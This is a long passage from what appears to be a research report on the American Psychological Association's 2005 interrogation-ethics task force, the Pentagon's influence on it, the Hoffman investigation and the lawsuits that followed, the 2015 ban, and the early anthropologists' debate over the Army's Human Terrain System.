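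Arrigo asked whether anyone outside could hold psychologists to account when their work depended on secrecy. Without independent review, she wrote, nobody could tell a justified moral compromise from self-interest or incompetence. Koocher, who took part as a representative of the board, rejected her premise. But when she asked whether the APA should expel psychologists who contributed to coercive interrogation, he called the question naive because the APA would probably never learn of such conduct, which was very close to her own argument about secrecy.

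The chair also invited suggestions for observers. Anton proposed Newman within twenty minutes, and Banks agreed ten minutes later. Newman got a place the same day. None of the outside members later recalled knowing that Newman was married to Dunivin. Arrigo proposed a medical ethicist from the American Medical Association, but nobody took up the suggestion.

### Three days in June

The task force met at the American Psychological Association's headquarters in Washington from June 24 to 26, 2005, and Behnke wrote the report as the members talked. The first of the twelve statements in the *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) forbids psychologists to take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Nobody at the meeting opposed this, but they disagreed about what the words meant, since by then the press had reported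 how narrowly the Justice Department defined torture.

On the first day Wessells argued that psychologists should use the definitions in the Geneva Conventions and other international agreements, whatever the government's position. He said the APA would damage itself if it supported American law where that law contradicted international law. Arrigo and Thomas backed him. The Pentagon's members replied that they agreed with the conventions in principle but, as officials, could not accept a standard that differed from American law.

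That is a respectable position for an official, who serves an elected government and should not pick which of its laws to follow. But the APA was a private association, and its ethics code could set stricter rules for psychologists than the law did. Yet Koocher, who did not work for the Pentagon, called international law a "distraction". The final report encourages psychologists to read the Geneva Conventions and records that members disagreed about the place of human rights standards in the ethics code.

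Hoffman and colleagues thought that a stricter standard might have led the Pentagon to hire fewer psychologists, or might have pressured it to change its policy. There is no way to know which. APA leaders feared that the Pentagon would replace psychologists, and the most likely replacements were psychiatrists, who competed with psychologists for influence in the military. But other associations of health professionals later took stricter positions than the APA. If the APA and these associations had all taken strict positions at the same time, the Pentagon would have found it harder to play one profession off against another.

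On the second day the group discussed a paragraph in Behnke's draft that barred psychologists from advising on techniques that would cause psychological distress. It made an exception for any "clear, legitimate purpose, such as to prevent future acts of violence", which covered almost any reason for questioning a suspected terrorist. The paragraph still ruled out causing distress as punishment or to get a confession, but several of the Pentagon's members opposed even this limited ban. Banks wrote out a replacement by hand, building on a concern that Arrigo had raised about innocent prisoners. It became the eighth statement, under which psychologists who advise on techniques "are mindful" that the prisoner may have done nothing wrong and may know nothing useful. A psychologist could follow that statement and still recommend a technique meant to cause distress.

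Wessells then tried to get the group either to name forbidden techniques in the text, such as sleep deprivation and stress positions, or to say when a psychologist could help inflict pain or distress. Lefever also wanted specific rules, though he would have permitted much more than Wessells. He told the investigators that he gave up when he saw that the APA's leaders would not insist on them, and he considered the result a failure of leadership.

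Behnke warned that too much detail could "cause difficulties", and he promised to put the examples in a separate casebook. Shumate disliked that idea too, saying examples would alarm people. He added that the APA could write a casebook independent of the government's position, but psychologists employed by the Pentagon could not. The task force had the same problem, because these psychologists held two thirds of its votes.

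The report also leaves out the best-known sentence in the code's first principle, which asks psychologists to "take care to do no harm", but quotes the sentence after it. Behnke said he could not remember why. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that he left it out deliberately because several members did not regard pain or distress as necessarily harmful.

### The psychologist as safety monitor

The best argument for keeping psychologists in interrogations is that a psychologist who is watching can recognize when an interrogator is becoming harsher and step in early. People with complete control over others tend to use it more and more harshly unless someone stops them. Psychologists call this behavioral drift, and often cite the Stanford prison experiment, in which Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners. Interrogators may not notice the drift in themselves.

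SERE schools already relied on psychologists for this, even though their "prisoners" were American volunteers. The danger must be greater in a real prison, where the staff believe a prisoner may have helped to kill thousands of people. A ban on psychologists also would not stop the questioning, which continued at Guantánamo after the FBI's agents left. Supporters could also point to experience. James told the task force how he had worked to reduce abuses at Abu Ghraib, and Dunivin told the investigators that by 2005 psychologists were doing a good job of keeping interrogators from using abusive methods. Psychiatric News' *Report Details Psychology Association's Role In Interrogation* quotes a broader defense that Behnke gave in 2007: "Interrogation is an inherently psychological practice", at least when people conduct it ethically and competently.

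Hoffman and colleagues accepted much of this. They assumed that an interrogator who deliberately causes distress needs a monitor, and agreed that psychologists would be among the best candidates. But they objected that the guidelines also asked the same psychologist to help make the interrogation effective. They called it "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous" to expect one person to do both.

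They had several reasons. The psychologist and the interrogator are partners who will probably have to work together again. With no list of forbidden techniques, the psychologist can only offer a personal judgment that things have gone too far, which a commander can easily overrule. In a real interrogation, unlike an exercise at a SERE school, people may also worry that stopping will let a terrorist attack go ahead. A confident psychologist might resist these pressures, but others might not. Zierhoffer, in the published part of her exchange about Slahi's hallucinations, had raised no objection.

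The task force could have avoided the conflict by allowing psychologists to monitor interrogations but not to advise on them. Gelles pointed out that this would also have stopped psychologists from giving ordinary advice to criminal investigators. His objection makes sense for police work, where a suspect has a lawyer and a judge can throw out a forced confession, but it is weaker for Guantánamo, where prisoners lacked those protections. Some defenders of the report said they had only meant psychologists to recommend ways of building rapport, a limit the task force could have written down but did not.

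### Why the dissenters signed

Wessells, Arrigo and Thomas all approved the report at the end of the meeting. They later acknowledged that a formal refusal might have made a difference.

Wessells approved the document mainly because of the promised casebook, which was also an important reason for Arrigo. Both believed the document was temporary and that the real limits would follow. Wessells remembered pressing Behnke for a date and hearing that the casebook would take four to six months, but it never appeared. The approved text supports their account, because it includes a recommendation for a companion document with examples and a request that readers view the task force's work as "an initial step".

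The three dissenters also felt outnumbered. Arrigo and Thomas described intense pressure from a larger, all-male group to let the APA say clearly that it was against torture. All three mentioned groupthink, the tendency of people in a close group to suppress their doubts, which evidently affected them even though psychologists know it well.

Before leaving, the members voted seven to one, with one abstention, to say nothing about their discussions beyond the report and any joint statements. Some argued that privacy allowed franker debate, but the rule also made it harder for the dissenters to explain in public what they had asked for and why they had settled for less.

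Behnke and other APA leaders later cited the three signatures as proof that a diverse group had agreed. The White House had made similar use of George Ball's dissent over Vietnam, but Ball never had to sign a statement that he agreed. Hoffman and colleagues considered it unfair to treat the signatures as evidence of consensus, given how the APA had chosen the members and managed the meeting.

### Adopted within a week

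The task force finished on Sunday, June 26. By Friday, July 1, the APA's board had declared an emergency and adopted the report as official policy. The Council of Representatives could have debated it at a meeting scheduled for about six weeks later. Long-serving officials could remember only a few earlier emergencies, such as the need to refinance an APA loan before interest rates rose.

Levant described the emergency to the board: "APA and psychology are getting pretty well trashed in the media". On the first day of the meeting, the *New York Times* had compared the APA's unclear rules with the stricter guidelines of the American Psychiatric Association, and staff expected a critical article in the *New Yorker*. The Pentagon was also in a hurry. Banks wrote that the Army's surgeon general would soon appear before the Senate, where the APA's support would "mean a lot". An APA lobbyist reported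 that an assistant to Defense Secretary Rumsfeld would be waiting by the fax machine for the text.

The directors voted in short emails, without meeting. Eleven of the twelve indicated their support, one of them two days after the rest, according to the corrected text of *Independent Review Report* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015). The only director to propose a significant change was Diane Halpern, the previous year's president, who wanted to add evidence that torture is a poor way to get good information. Behnke replied that the task force had not said so and might not be comfortable doing so, and the communications director hoped that the suggestion was "dead in the water". Even Burney and Leso's memo had made much the same point, but the APA left it out of its ethics document.

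The APA published the report on July 5. Its press release said the council had endorsed it, but the council had not voted. *APA Interrogation Policies* lists this among several errors. That day Banks and Behnke discussed the question they expected reporters to ask, which Banks phrased as "What is the level of psychological distress that moves it into abuse?" The guidelines do not answer it. Two days later the *New York Times* printed a letter, drafted by Behnke and signed by Levant, that called the guidelines "strict".

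### What the APA stood to gain

According to Hoffman and colleagues, the APA's officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon. The Pentagon was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave the field millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It had also run a program that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which normally only physicians could do. In early 2005, the Army was deciding what part psychologists and psychiatrists would play in interrogations. APA officials hoped to influence the decision, and they celebrated in 2006 when the new policies gave psychologists the leading role. The investigators found that the officials also wanted better press coverage and growth for the profession.

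Behnke said that the subject was new and the APA had not wanted to go "too far in either direction". Defenders of the report called the officials who worked on it heroes and accused the critics of being hostile to the military.

The investigators also rejected some of the worst accusations. They found no evidence that APA officials knew of a program of harsh techniques or meant to supply the expert approval that the Justice Department's opinions had made so useful to interrogators. But they found that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more.

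An email published in *All the President's Psychologists* (2015), a report by critics of the APA, raises the possibility that the CIA also influenced the guidelines. On the day they came out, Mumford told Hubbard that "very carefully selected" members had represented Hubbard's views well. Yet the task force had rejected Hubbard's main argument, that the ethics code should not apply, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the APA's links with the CIA had affected the outcome. Mumford may have been flattering a useful contact. The evidence of Pentagon influence is much stronger, and includes drafts, a letter naming members and a paragraph in Banks's handwriting. If the investigators read that evidence correctly, this was capture, because the body responsible for the profession's ethics was asking an Army psychologist what ethics rules the Army wanted.

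### The guidelines and the Pentagon's own rules

| Guideline | What the Pentagon already had | What the APA added |
|---|---|---|
| No part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | American law, as the administration's lawyers read it | An ethical duty to report such acts |
| Methods should be safe, legal, ethical and effective | The same phrase in a Guantánamo memo from 2004 | Professional approval |
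| A psychologist should not both treat a prisoner and advise on the interrogation | Guantánamo draft procedures from 2002 that kept the consultation team out of treatment | A rule for the whole profession |
| No use of medical records against a prisoner's safety and well-being | Interest in keeping access to the records, at Banks's request | A limit on use, but not on access |
| The ethics code applies to all work that people do as psychologists | No objection from its members on the task force | The possibility of discipline by the APA |

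*Safe, Legal, Ethical, and Effective*, a Truthout article calling for the APA to annul the report, describes the report as little more than an endorsement of guidelines the military already followed. That is accurate for interrogation techniques, since neither the Pentagon's 2005 rules nor the APA's prohibited stress positions or sleep deprivation. The ban Wessells wanted would have gone beyond the Pentagon's rules and might have become a constraint if psychologists had obeyed it. The Pentagon could accept the wording that replaced his proposals because it required no change.

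The rule about records was a weaker limit than it looked. Banks argued that a psychologist needed access to them in order to protect prisoners, for instance by noticing that a man was diabetic before an interrogator rewarded him with candy. That benefit was real, but the same file might record a phobia, and once the psychologist had read it, nobody could easily check how they used the knowledge. Gregg Bloche, a law professor, urged Behnke to forbid access altogether, but Behnke left the rule unchanged.

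The last guideline in the table was the most valuable. If Hubbard had won the argument, a psychologist at a secret prison could have claimed that professional ethics did not apply there. Behnke called it an easy point to make, and the Pentagon did not resist it, but it gave critics a basis for filing complaints against individual psychologists. It also had a large gap. Under the APA's 2002 ethics code, psychologists who could not resolve a conflict between ethics and the law could follow the law. The guidelines repeated this, while adding that psychologists could refuse orders that violated basic human rights. The APA would therefore accept either refusing such an order or obeying it. To discipline anyone for going further than the law allowed, it would need evidence from inside a classified program, and Koocher had already told Arrigo not to expect any.

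## 2005 to 2026: refusals, the Hoffman report and the ban

The APA adopted its task force's report in less than a week. Two physicians' associations did not settle the same question until 2006, when both told their members to stay out of interrogations. The Pentagon responded by giving psychologists preference for the work. Some APA members wanted their own association to refuse too, but it did not do so until 2015. By then Congress, the Supreme Court and President Barack Obama had ended most of the methods in dispute.

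### Two associations refuse

In a May 2006 position statement, the American Psychiatric Association told psychiatrists not to take part directly in interrogating anyone in custody. They could not sit in the interrogation room, ask or suggest questions, or advise on techniques for a particular prisoner. They could still teach interrogators about mental illness or the harm a technique might do.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians in every specialty, adopted a similar rule in June. Physicians could help develop humane interrogation strategies for general training, but they could not conduct an interrogation or participate directly in one. The AMA also rejected the safety-monitor argument that had mattered so much at the APA. It counted watching an interrogation in order to intervene as direct participation.

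| | American Psychiatric Association | AMA | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on a particular prisoner's interrogation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Watching in order to step in | Forbidden, like any presence in the room | Forbidden | Allowed, and a main reason for taking part |
| General training of interrogators | Allowed | Allowed if the methods are humane | Allowed |
| Form of the rule | Position statement | Ethics opinion | Policy interpreting the ethics code |

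The AMA reasoned that a doctor who helps question prisoners undermines the role of doctors as healers. Psychologists could fairly object that many of them have never been healers, since they select pilots, study memory or advise the police, but this objection is weaker for the consultation teams. Leso had arrived at Guantánamo expecting to treat soldiers, and interrogators wanted the kind of knowledge clinicians have, such as what frightens a person.

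Both physicians' associations still allowed some work with interrogators. A psychiatrist could lecture at an interrogation school on the effects of isolation, for example, but would have no control over how the students used what they learned.

### The Pentagon chooses psychologists

In June 2006 William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, issued an instruction that physicians would not ordinarily serve as behavioral science consultants. They could do so only with the assistant secretary's approval, when qualified psychologists were unavailable for critical work. Hoffman and colleagues recount that Winkenwerder told reporters the APA's "clear support" had influenced the Pentagon's thinking, and noted that the American Psychiatric Association had not offered the same.

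This evidence of substitution is unusually direct, because the official who made the choice explained it in public. But the psychiatrists' refusal probably did little to hinder the Pentagon. Psychologists already did much of the work, and the Army Medical Command's policy of October 2006 followed Banks's earlier draft almost word for word. The Army also continued to allow psychiatrists to take part, and a few took its course for consultants.

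The psychiatrists withheld their approval by refusing, but the APA had already given its own. The Army found the APA's approval useful for a long time. Its 2013 policy on consultants still included the full text of the task force's report, although the APA's Council withdrew the report that year.

The instruction also gave the APA more leverage than it had in 2005, when its leaders feared that psychiatrists would replace psychologists who made demands. Now the psychiatrists had ruled themselves out, and the Pentagon had said in writing that it preferred psychologists. By Hirschman's reasoning, a threat to leave should have been more effective than before, but the APA's officials were celebrating the Pentagon's preference and made no such threat.

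### Behnke and Banks

From 2005 until at least 2008, Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, cleared the association's important public statements on interrogation with Morgan Banks. Before he gave an interview, drafted a letter for the APA's president or advised the ethics committee, he regularly asked Banks whether the wording suited the military. He told Banks that "discretion about prior review is essential". In two 2007 emails, they discussed how to delete their correspondence securely.

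After some members sent the APA's president a strong letter about reports of abuse, Behnke also helped Banks write the president a strong letter in response. The president therefore received the Army's opinion partly in the words of the APA's own ethics director. When the commander at Guantánamo asked Banks for a statement on psychologists in interrogations, Banks asked Behnke to help draft it.

In 2006 Behnke began teaching ethics on the Army's new two-week course for consultation teams at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. The Pentagon paid between $1,250 and $5,000 a class, and most of the money appears to have gone to the APA. In his annual reports for 2006 and 2007, Behnke listed the classes as workshops in Sierra Vista, the town beside the base, and left out the word "interrogations". Norman Anderson, the APA's chief executive, learned about the contract from Hoffman's team and was visibly upset.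 Michael Honaker, Anderson's deputy, had known about the teaching and saw it as routine ethics training for an important group of psychologists.

Honaker had a point, because somebody should teach ethics to people who advise interrogators, and a civilian might do it more freely than an officer. In late 2006 a psychologist at Guantánamo asked Behnke to come to the base for a confidential consultation about an ethical problem. The APA's board would not let him go, so Behnke offered to meet in Washington. Someone who refuses all contact with an agency will probably never get such a request.

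But the secrecy made it hard for anyone to judge whether the relationship was doing any good. The emails record Behnke asking what the military would accept rather than using his access to press for stricter rules, which would have given him something to show the board. This supports the investigators' description of an undisclosed joint venture.

APA leaders who visited Guantánamo could not find out whether interrogators kept to the rules when there were no visitors. Ronald Levant went in October 2005 and Gerald Koocher in November 2006, each after a briefing from Banks. They met the commanders, who praised the prison. Koocher returned with photographs from the Pentagon and made a presentation that included a slide on the "interrogation yield". He later said he had told audiences that he was only passing on what the Pentagon had told the group.

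### The casebook, the Council and the referendum

Michael Wessells had approved the 2005 report because Behnke promised a casebook with real limits. Wessells resigned from the task force in early 2006, and five years later Behnke produced 30 pages of examples. Behnke told colleagues that the main aim had been to write answers that "would not cause us any problems", and planned to post them on the APA's website "quietly, very quietly".

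Behnke told the investigators that the Council of Representatives had made a casebook unnecessary by passing more specific resolutions from 2006 onward. Hoffman and colleagues did not accept this, because he had worked hard to weaken those resolutions. He would offer to help the sponsors of a strict proposal, soften its wording, and then persuade them to bring in the division that represented military psychologists, for the sake of consensus. He also planned where people would sit at lunch. Members who might have backed the strict version usually settled for the milder one.

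The Council's resolution of August 2007 did list forbidden techniques, as Wessells had wanted two years earlier. It banned waterboarding, hooding and stress positions, but it banned isolation and sleep deprivation only when they caused significant suffering or lasting harm. The Council removed that condition in February 2008. Neither the resolution nor the 2008 change was part of the enforceable ethics code.

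At the 2007 meeting, members also debated whether to restrict psychologists at sites like Guantánamo to treating people. Larry James warned that prisoners would die if psychologists left. Laurie Wagner, a psychologist from Dallas, answered that if prisoners' lives depended on having a psychologist there, the only ethical choice was to leave in protest. Both assumed that the place was dangerous, but James focused on prisoners who might be worse off without a psychologist, and Wagner on what psychologists were supporting by staying. The Council sided with James and rejected the restriction.

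The critics then bypassed the Council by petitioning for a vote of the whole membership, which was very unusual for the APA. Their proposal barred psychologists from working where the government held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent group protecting human rights. It passed in September 2008 with 59 percent of the vote, 8,792 to 6,157.

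The result changed little in practice. In February 2009 the Council considered how to carry it out. Banks sent a long email, most of which Behnke had written, asking military and intelligence psychologists to oppose the plan, and James met Behnke to prepare what he called a "battle plan of attack". The Council added "unlawful" to the resolution's title. The Pentagon had just reported, after a review that President Obama requested, that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions. On that reading, the Pentagon had no unlawful sites for psychologists to leave. James told the investigators, with some pride, that the other side had not done its homework.

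So the members had set a limit, but the agency they wanted to restrain could decide what the limit covered, as with the 2005 ban on cruel treatment.

The critics had more success with the rule that let psychologists obey the law when it conflicted with the ethics code. In August 2005 the Council asked the ethics committee to consider adding a reference to human rights. Behnke drafted the committee's refusal and spent four years obstructing the change. The Council then set a deadline, and in February 2010 it amended the code so that nobody could use the rule to justify violating human rights.

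Individual complaints did not lead to discipline. The APA closed a complaint against John Leso at the end of 2013 without bringing charges, almost seven years after a member had filed it. The investigators concluded that the APA had improperly handled complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them. The threat of discipline had been the most useful part of the 2005 guidelines, but it had little value while the people responsible for discipline did not want to impose it.

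### How the investigators worked

In a book published in October 2014, *New York Times* reporter James Risen accused the APA of helping the Bush administration justify its interrogation program. The next month, the APA's board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, to investigate. Over nearly eight months, he and six other lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews with 148 people, including former CIA and Pentagon officials and the APA's main critics.

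The evidence about the APA's own conduct is detailed because the APA opened its files and told its staff to cooperate. There is less evidence about the government. The lawyers had no subpoena power or security clearance, and some agencies had not yet answered their requests for documents. Scott Shumate, a task force member who had worked for the CIA, avoided the lawyers for months. Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist whom the CIA had asked to define the ethical boundaries for colleagues in interrogations, declined to meet them. The lawyers also relied on people's memories of events ten or more years old.

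The lawyers were also under time pressure, because the APA strongly preferred to have the report before the Council met in August 2015, though it set no deadline. They acknowledged that further work might lead to new conclusions, and they called their account of the government's motives a best effort.

The Hoffman report accused APA officials of "collusion," meaning that they had cooperated with Pentagon officials to keep the ethics rules no stricter than those officials wanted. This was a narrower charge than plotting to torture people.

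### The people named in the report answer

Many of the objections appear in *The Hoffman Report*, an online collection from the Society for Military Psychology, an APA division. Banks, James, Debra Dunivin and Russ Newman published a first reply in August 2015. In October they called the report a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief" that relied on guesswork. Richard Kilburg, another psychologist, complained that the report misrepresented interviews and assigned motives to people. When the four asked to see Hoffman's interview notes, the APA refused.

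Their main charge was that Hoffman had left out "very restrictive" Pentagon guidelines that governed interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo in 2005. If those guidelines already prevented abuse, an APA policy that matched them could hardly have permitted it. A task force of the military division made a similar argument to the APA's board.

Stephen Soldz and Steven Reisner, two of the APA's leading critics, had long argued that the military's written rules left room for methods such as isolation and sleep deprivation. Rumsfeld's April 2003 list was still in force when the APA's task force met, and it allowed interrogators to isolate prisoners and change their sleeping hours. But commanders could set narrower rules locally, so the list does not prove the military psychologists wrong.

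If they are right that the Pentagon's rules were already strict, they have a good defense against the charge of enabling torture. But this would weaken the claim that the APA restrained the Pentagon, because guidelines that copied those rules changed nothing. And however humane the Army's rules were, Behnke was not independent as ethics director, because his emails with Banks show that he secretly cleared statements with the Army.

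Hoffman issued a revised version of his report with a list of corrections on September 4, 2015, but kept the finding of collusion. In April 2016 the APA hired him again to examine the Pentagon policies that his critics said he had missed. Former chairs of the APA's ethics committee objected that he had a conflict of interest because he would be judging his own work. The Society for Military Psychology was still asking the board for a substantive answer in 2019.

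Banks, Dunivin, James, Newman and Behnke had already sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation in 2017. A judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case under a local law against suits that use the cost of litigation to silence public debate. Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act* explains that the law requires anyone who sues over speech on a public issue to produce evidence early, usually before they can demand documents from the other side.

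Banks, Dunivin and James appealed. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Court of Appeals ruled in 2023 that part of the law was invalid, but the full court unanimously upheld it in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) and returned the remaining questions to the panel. On May 15, 2026, the panel reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for discovery, when each side can obtain the other's evidence.

The ruling relied largely on a March 2005 guidance document for military psychologists, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports Hoffman's side. The judges thought a reasonable juror could read the document as contradicting his report. If the psychologists count as public officials, they must also show that he knew his statements were false or seriously doubted them. The committee argues that choosing one rational reading of an ambiguous document does not meet that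 test. TechFreedom (2026), an internet policy group, objected that the ruling left open whether posting a link to the report can count as republishing it.

Hoffman, his firm and the APA asked the full court to rehear the case, and both groups filed supporting briefs in June 2026. The courts have so far considered procedure and what a jury might conclude, but have not decided whether the report is accurate.

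### The ban and the withdrawal from Guantánamo

The APA published the report on July 10, 2015. Behnke left that month, and Anderson, Honaker and the communications director, Rhea Farberman, announced their departures. On August 7 the Council voted 157 to 1, with James opposed, to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations.

Under the new policy, psychologists may not conduct, supervise, attend or assist such an interrogation for a military or intelligence agency or its contractors. They also may not advise on conditions of confinement that would make one easier. They may still give general advice on humane ways to gather information if it does not concern a particular prisoner. This is roughly the rule that the physicians had adopted nine years earlier. The APA also tried to fix the weakness of the 2008 referendum by relying on United Nations authorities, as well as American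 ones, to judge whether a site violates international law. At a site that does, psychologists may treat American personnel, but they may work with prisoners only on the prisoners' behalf or for an independent human rights group.

This time the Pentagon changed its practice. By the end of 2015 General John Kelly, who oversaw Guantánamo from the regional command, had ordered psychologists there to withdraw from a wide range of work with prisoners. The ban meets the definition of a constraint and does well on the five questions used in this report to assess every limit. The profession wrote it, and it went beyond the Pentagon's own rules. Outsiders could check whether psychologists were still at work more easily than how an interrogator behaved. A psychologist who received a forbidden request could cite a clear rule and refuse.

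The ban, however, changed who worked with the prisoners, and nothing suggests that it changed how interrogators treated them. Guantánamo held only about a hundred men by then, and the government had been questioning most of them for more than a decade. With the withdrawal, prisoners lost the care of military psychologists as well as their attention during interrogations.

On January 8, 2016, Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon personnel official, wrote to the APA asking it to reconsider. Officials could reasonably argue that Congress and the president had by then set humane rules for interrogation, and that a private association was keeping trained people away from lawful work the elected government wanted done. Military psychologists added that they could help prevent attacks, and they worried about the careers of students entering the field. The APA could answer that it was telling only its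 own members what they could do as psychologists, and that the Pentagon remained free to question prisoners without them.

In August 2018 the Council rejected the best-supported attempt to loosen the ban, a proposal to let military psychologists treat prisoners at Guantánamo and similar sites again. Supporters said the prisoners needed care. Opponents doubted that prisoners could trust a psychologist who answered to their jailers. That worry was reasonable, because consultation teams had previously used prisoners' fears against them.

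The ban remains APA policy, but it is weaker than the vote suggests. In 2016 the APA added a standard to its ethics code that forbids psychologists to engage in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading behavior, and the APA can discipline members who break it. It did not add the wider ban on national security interrogations to the code. A military psychologist needs a state license but not APA membership, as Banks had shown by resigning. Many states use the ethics code in their licensing rules, so a standard in the code can apply to psychologists who are beyond the reach of APA policy.

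### What ended the harsh methods

Most of the legal changes came well before the ban.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act | Banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in American custody, and limited the Pentagon to techniques in the Army's field manual |
| June 2006 | The Supreme Court decided *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* | Applied the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards to the conflict with al Qaeda |
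| September 2006 | The Army issued a new field manual | Forbade waterboarding, hooding, forced nudity and the use of dogs, but still allowed interrogators to isolate some prisoners |
| January 2009 | President Obama signed an executive order | Held the CIA to the same manual and told it to close its prisons |
| November 2015 | Congress passed a defense bill | Made the manual's limits binding by law on every agency |

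These decisions explain the end of the harsh methods much better than anything the professions did. The Pentagon changed its rules while psychologists were present and the APA was defending their role. The CIA's rules changed in 2009, six years before the APA's ban. Psychologists such as Dunivin and James may well have restrained some interrogators by 2005. But the conduct they hoped to prevent was becoming illegal at the same time, so crediting them with an improvement after 2005 would require much better evidence than their own accounts.

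An insider did help push for the 2005 law, though he was not a psychologist. Captain Ian Fishback, an Army officer who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq, spent 17 months asking his superiors which standards governed the treatment of prisoners. When they gave him no clear answer, he wrote to Senator John McCain in September 2005. The Senate approved McCain's amendment the next month by 90 votes to 9, despite a White House veto threat. The APA also supported the amendment. Like Mora, Fishback knew what was happening because he was inside, but he got a result by going to someone the Pentagon could not overrule.

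The physicians' refusal had little visible effect on the CIA. Its interrogators were still depriving a prisoner of sleep in November 2007, well over a year after the AMA had told doctors not to take part. The Justice Department's opinion allowing the method that year again relied on medical staff to monitor the prisoner. Even when a professional association refuses, an agency needs only a few willing members of the profession, and those who work in secret have little reason to fear discipline.

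Refusal might have mattered more in 2002, when the government still valued the professional associations' approval, than it did by 2015, when hardly anyone was asking for it. Between 2002 and 2005, government lawyers repeatedly cited health professionals as a safeguard when they approved harsh techniques. If the APA, the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association had all forbidden their members to serve in that role in 2002, the lawyers would have found it harder to justify the techniques. Still, they might have managed without the safeguard, or the CIA might have found doctors and psychologists who ignored their associations, as it evidently could in 2007.

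## 2005 to 2009: anthropologists and the Army's Human Terrain System

The psychologists' association approved interrogation work in 2005 and forbade it ten years later. The American Anthropological Association (AAA) objected to its members' war work much sooner, while the Army was still recruiting for the Human Terrain System. The Army expanded the program anyway and filled most of the jobs with other people.

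### From a database to a team

In December 2004 Hriar Cabayan, who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist by training, to help build a cultural database for Army brigades in Iraq. The database was meant to fit on a laptop that soldiers could use in the field, according to Newsweek (2013). McFate's group began with Diyala Province and asked American intelligence agencies about its tribes. Some agencies counted seven and others hundreds. The group's own survey tentatively found 87 major tribal groups.

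Steve Fondacaro, then an Army colonel, tested the database in Iraq in the fall of 2005. He expected overworked brigade staffs to treat it as an "expensive footrest" (McFate and Fondacaro, 2011, *Reflections on the Human Terrain System During the First 4 Years*). He thought the brigades needed social scientists on their staffs instead. Others had the same idea, including Don Smith, an Army Reserve captain who told Newsweek that it came to him at his kitchen table. Smith became the first manager of the Human Terrain System and Fondacaro the second, with McFate as senior social scientist.

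The intelligence office of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command took on the project in 2006, and the founders proposed a $20 million trial of five teams. Each team would have five people, including a social scientist, not necessarily an anthropologist. The teams would talk to local people, aid organizations and soldiers, and use what they learned to answer a commander's questions. The first team went to Khost, Afghanistan, in February 2007.

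A few months later Central Command, which ran both wars, raised the number of teams from 5 to 26. McFate and Fondacaro, the program's founders, called this a "catastrophic success". They would have preferred to grow slowly, but they had no way to refuse or delay the order.

### McFate's case for working from inside

McFate believed American troops often used force because they misread what they saw. Early in the Iraq war, many Marines assumed a black flag was the opposite of a white one and marked an enemy's house, but many Shia families flew them as a religious symbol. A Special Forces officer said American troops had fired on wedding parties after mistaking celebratory gunfire for an attack. A social scientist on a brigade's staff could explain such customs before anyone fired, or tell the commander which tribal leader to talk to.

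McFate's argument for taking part differed from the psychologists'. She expected better knowledge to change commanders' decisions, and she was not asking the Army to accept a rule forbidding certain actions.

When commanders in Iraq formally requested teams in April 2007, they too hoped to reduce casualties among both their own troops and Iraqis, but they also wanted to "improve operational decisions and chances for mission success". These aims are compatible when the violence is a mistake, as it was with the flags, but can conflict when a commander means to use force and needs to know whom to use it on. McFate and Fondacaro later wrote that they had believed, "perhaps naively", that cultural understanding restrains violence rather than enabling it.

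They also thought that social scientists could improve a commander's plans by disagreeing with the intelligence staff. A Marine officer who had worked with a team agreed, saying that planners need people who bring new perspectives. George Ball had played a similar role in the debates over Vietnam but did not change the policy. A brigade commander deciding between a raid and a meeting may be easier to persuade than a president, but can still order the raid after hearing the objections.

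### The promise to stay out of targeting

The founders set one explicit limit: choosing people to kill or capture was outside the teams' mission. The first team's brigade tested this limit almost at once by putting the team in its intelligence office. It reasoned that the team dealt in information, and that information is like intelligence. The brigade commander, Colonel Marty Schweitzer, later called this "dead wrong". According to McFate and Fondacaro, the arrangement led to too much secrecy and threatened to draw the team into targeting. They thought the teams belonged with the officers who planned nonlethal work, such as repairs and farm projects.

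The limit differed from the Army's existing practice, since military intelligence at the time mostly looked for targets. But it applied only to the teams. The brigade still had other people to pick targets, and the commander decided where to place the team and which questions it answered. A team that objected to how a commander used its work could argue with him or leave, but it could not overrule him.

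### Two years of study at the AAA

The AAA had begun examining this kind of work before most of its members had heard of the program. In November 2005 its executive board authorized a commission on anthropologists' work with security and intelligence agencies. One reason was a dispute over whether the association's newspaper should print those agencies' job advertisements.

*Final Report* (Peacock, Albro and colleagues, 2007) presents the commission's findings. The eight commissioners included Laura McNamara, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, Kerry Fosher, who worked for Marine Corps intelligence, and skeptics of military work such as David Price. The commission worked for two years and wrote monthly columns for the membership, whereas the psychologists' task force had met for three days and agreed to keep its discussions private.

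On his university blog, the anthropologist Charles Menzies (2009) recalled two of the debate's precedents. In 1919 Franz Boas publicly criticized archaeologists who had spied for the US Navy in Central America during the First World War, and the AAA censured him. In 1970 Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen objected to anthropologists' part in counterinsurgency work in Thailand. The next year the AAA adopted its first ethics code, under which anthropologists' "paramount responsibility" was to the people they studied.

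The commission's most difficult discussions were about an anthropologist who does fieldwork among local people to support a military operation. Members first debated this as a hypothetical case, before they learned about the Human Terrain System.

### The board's statement of October 2007

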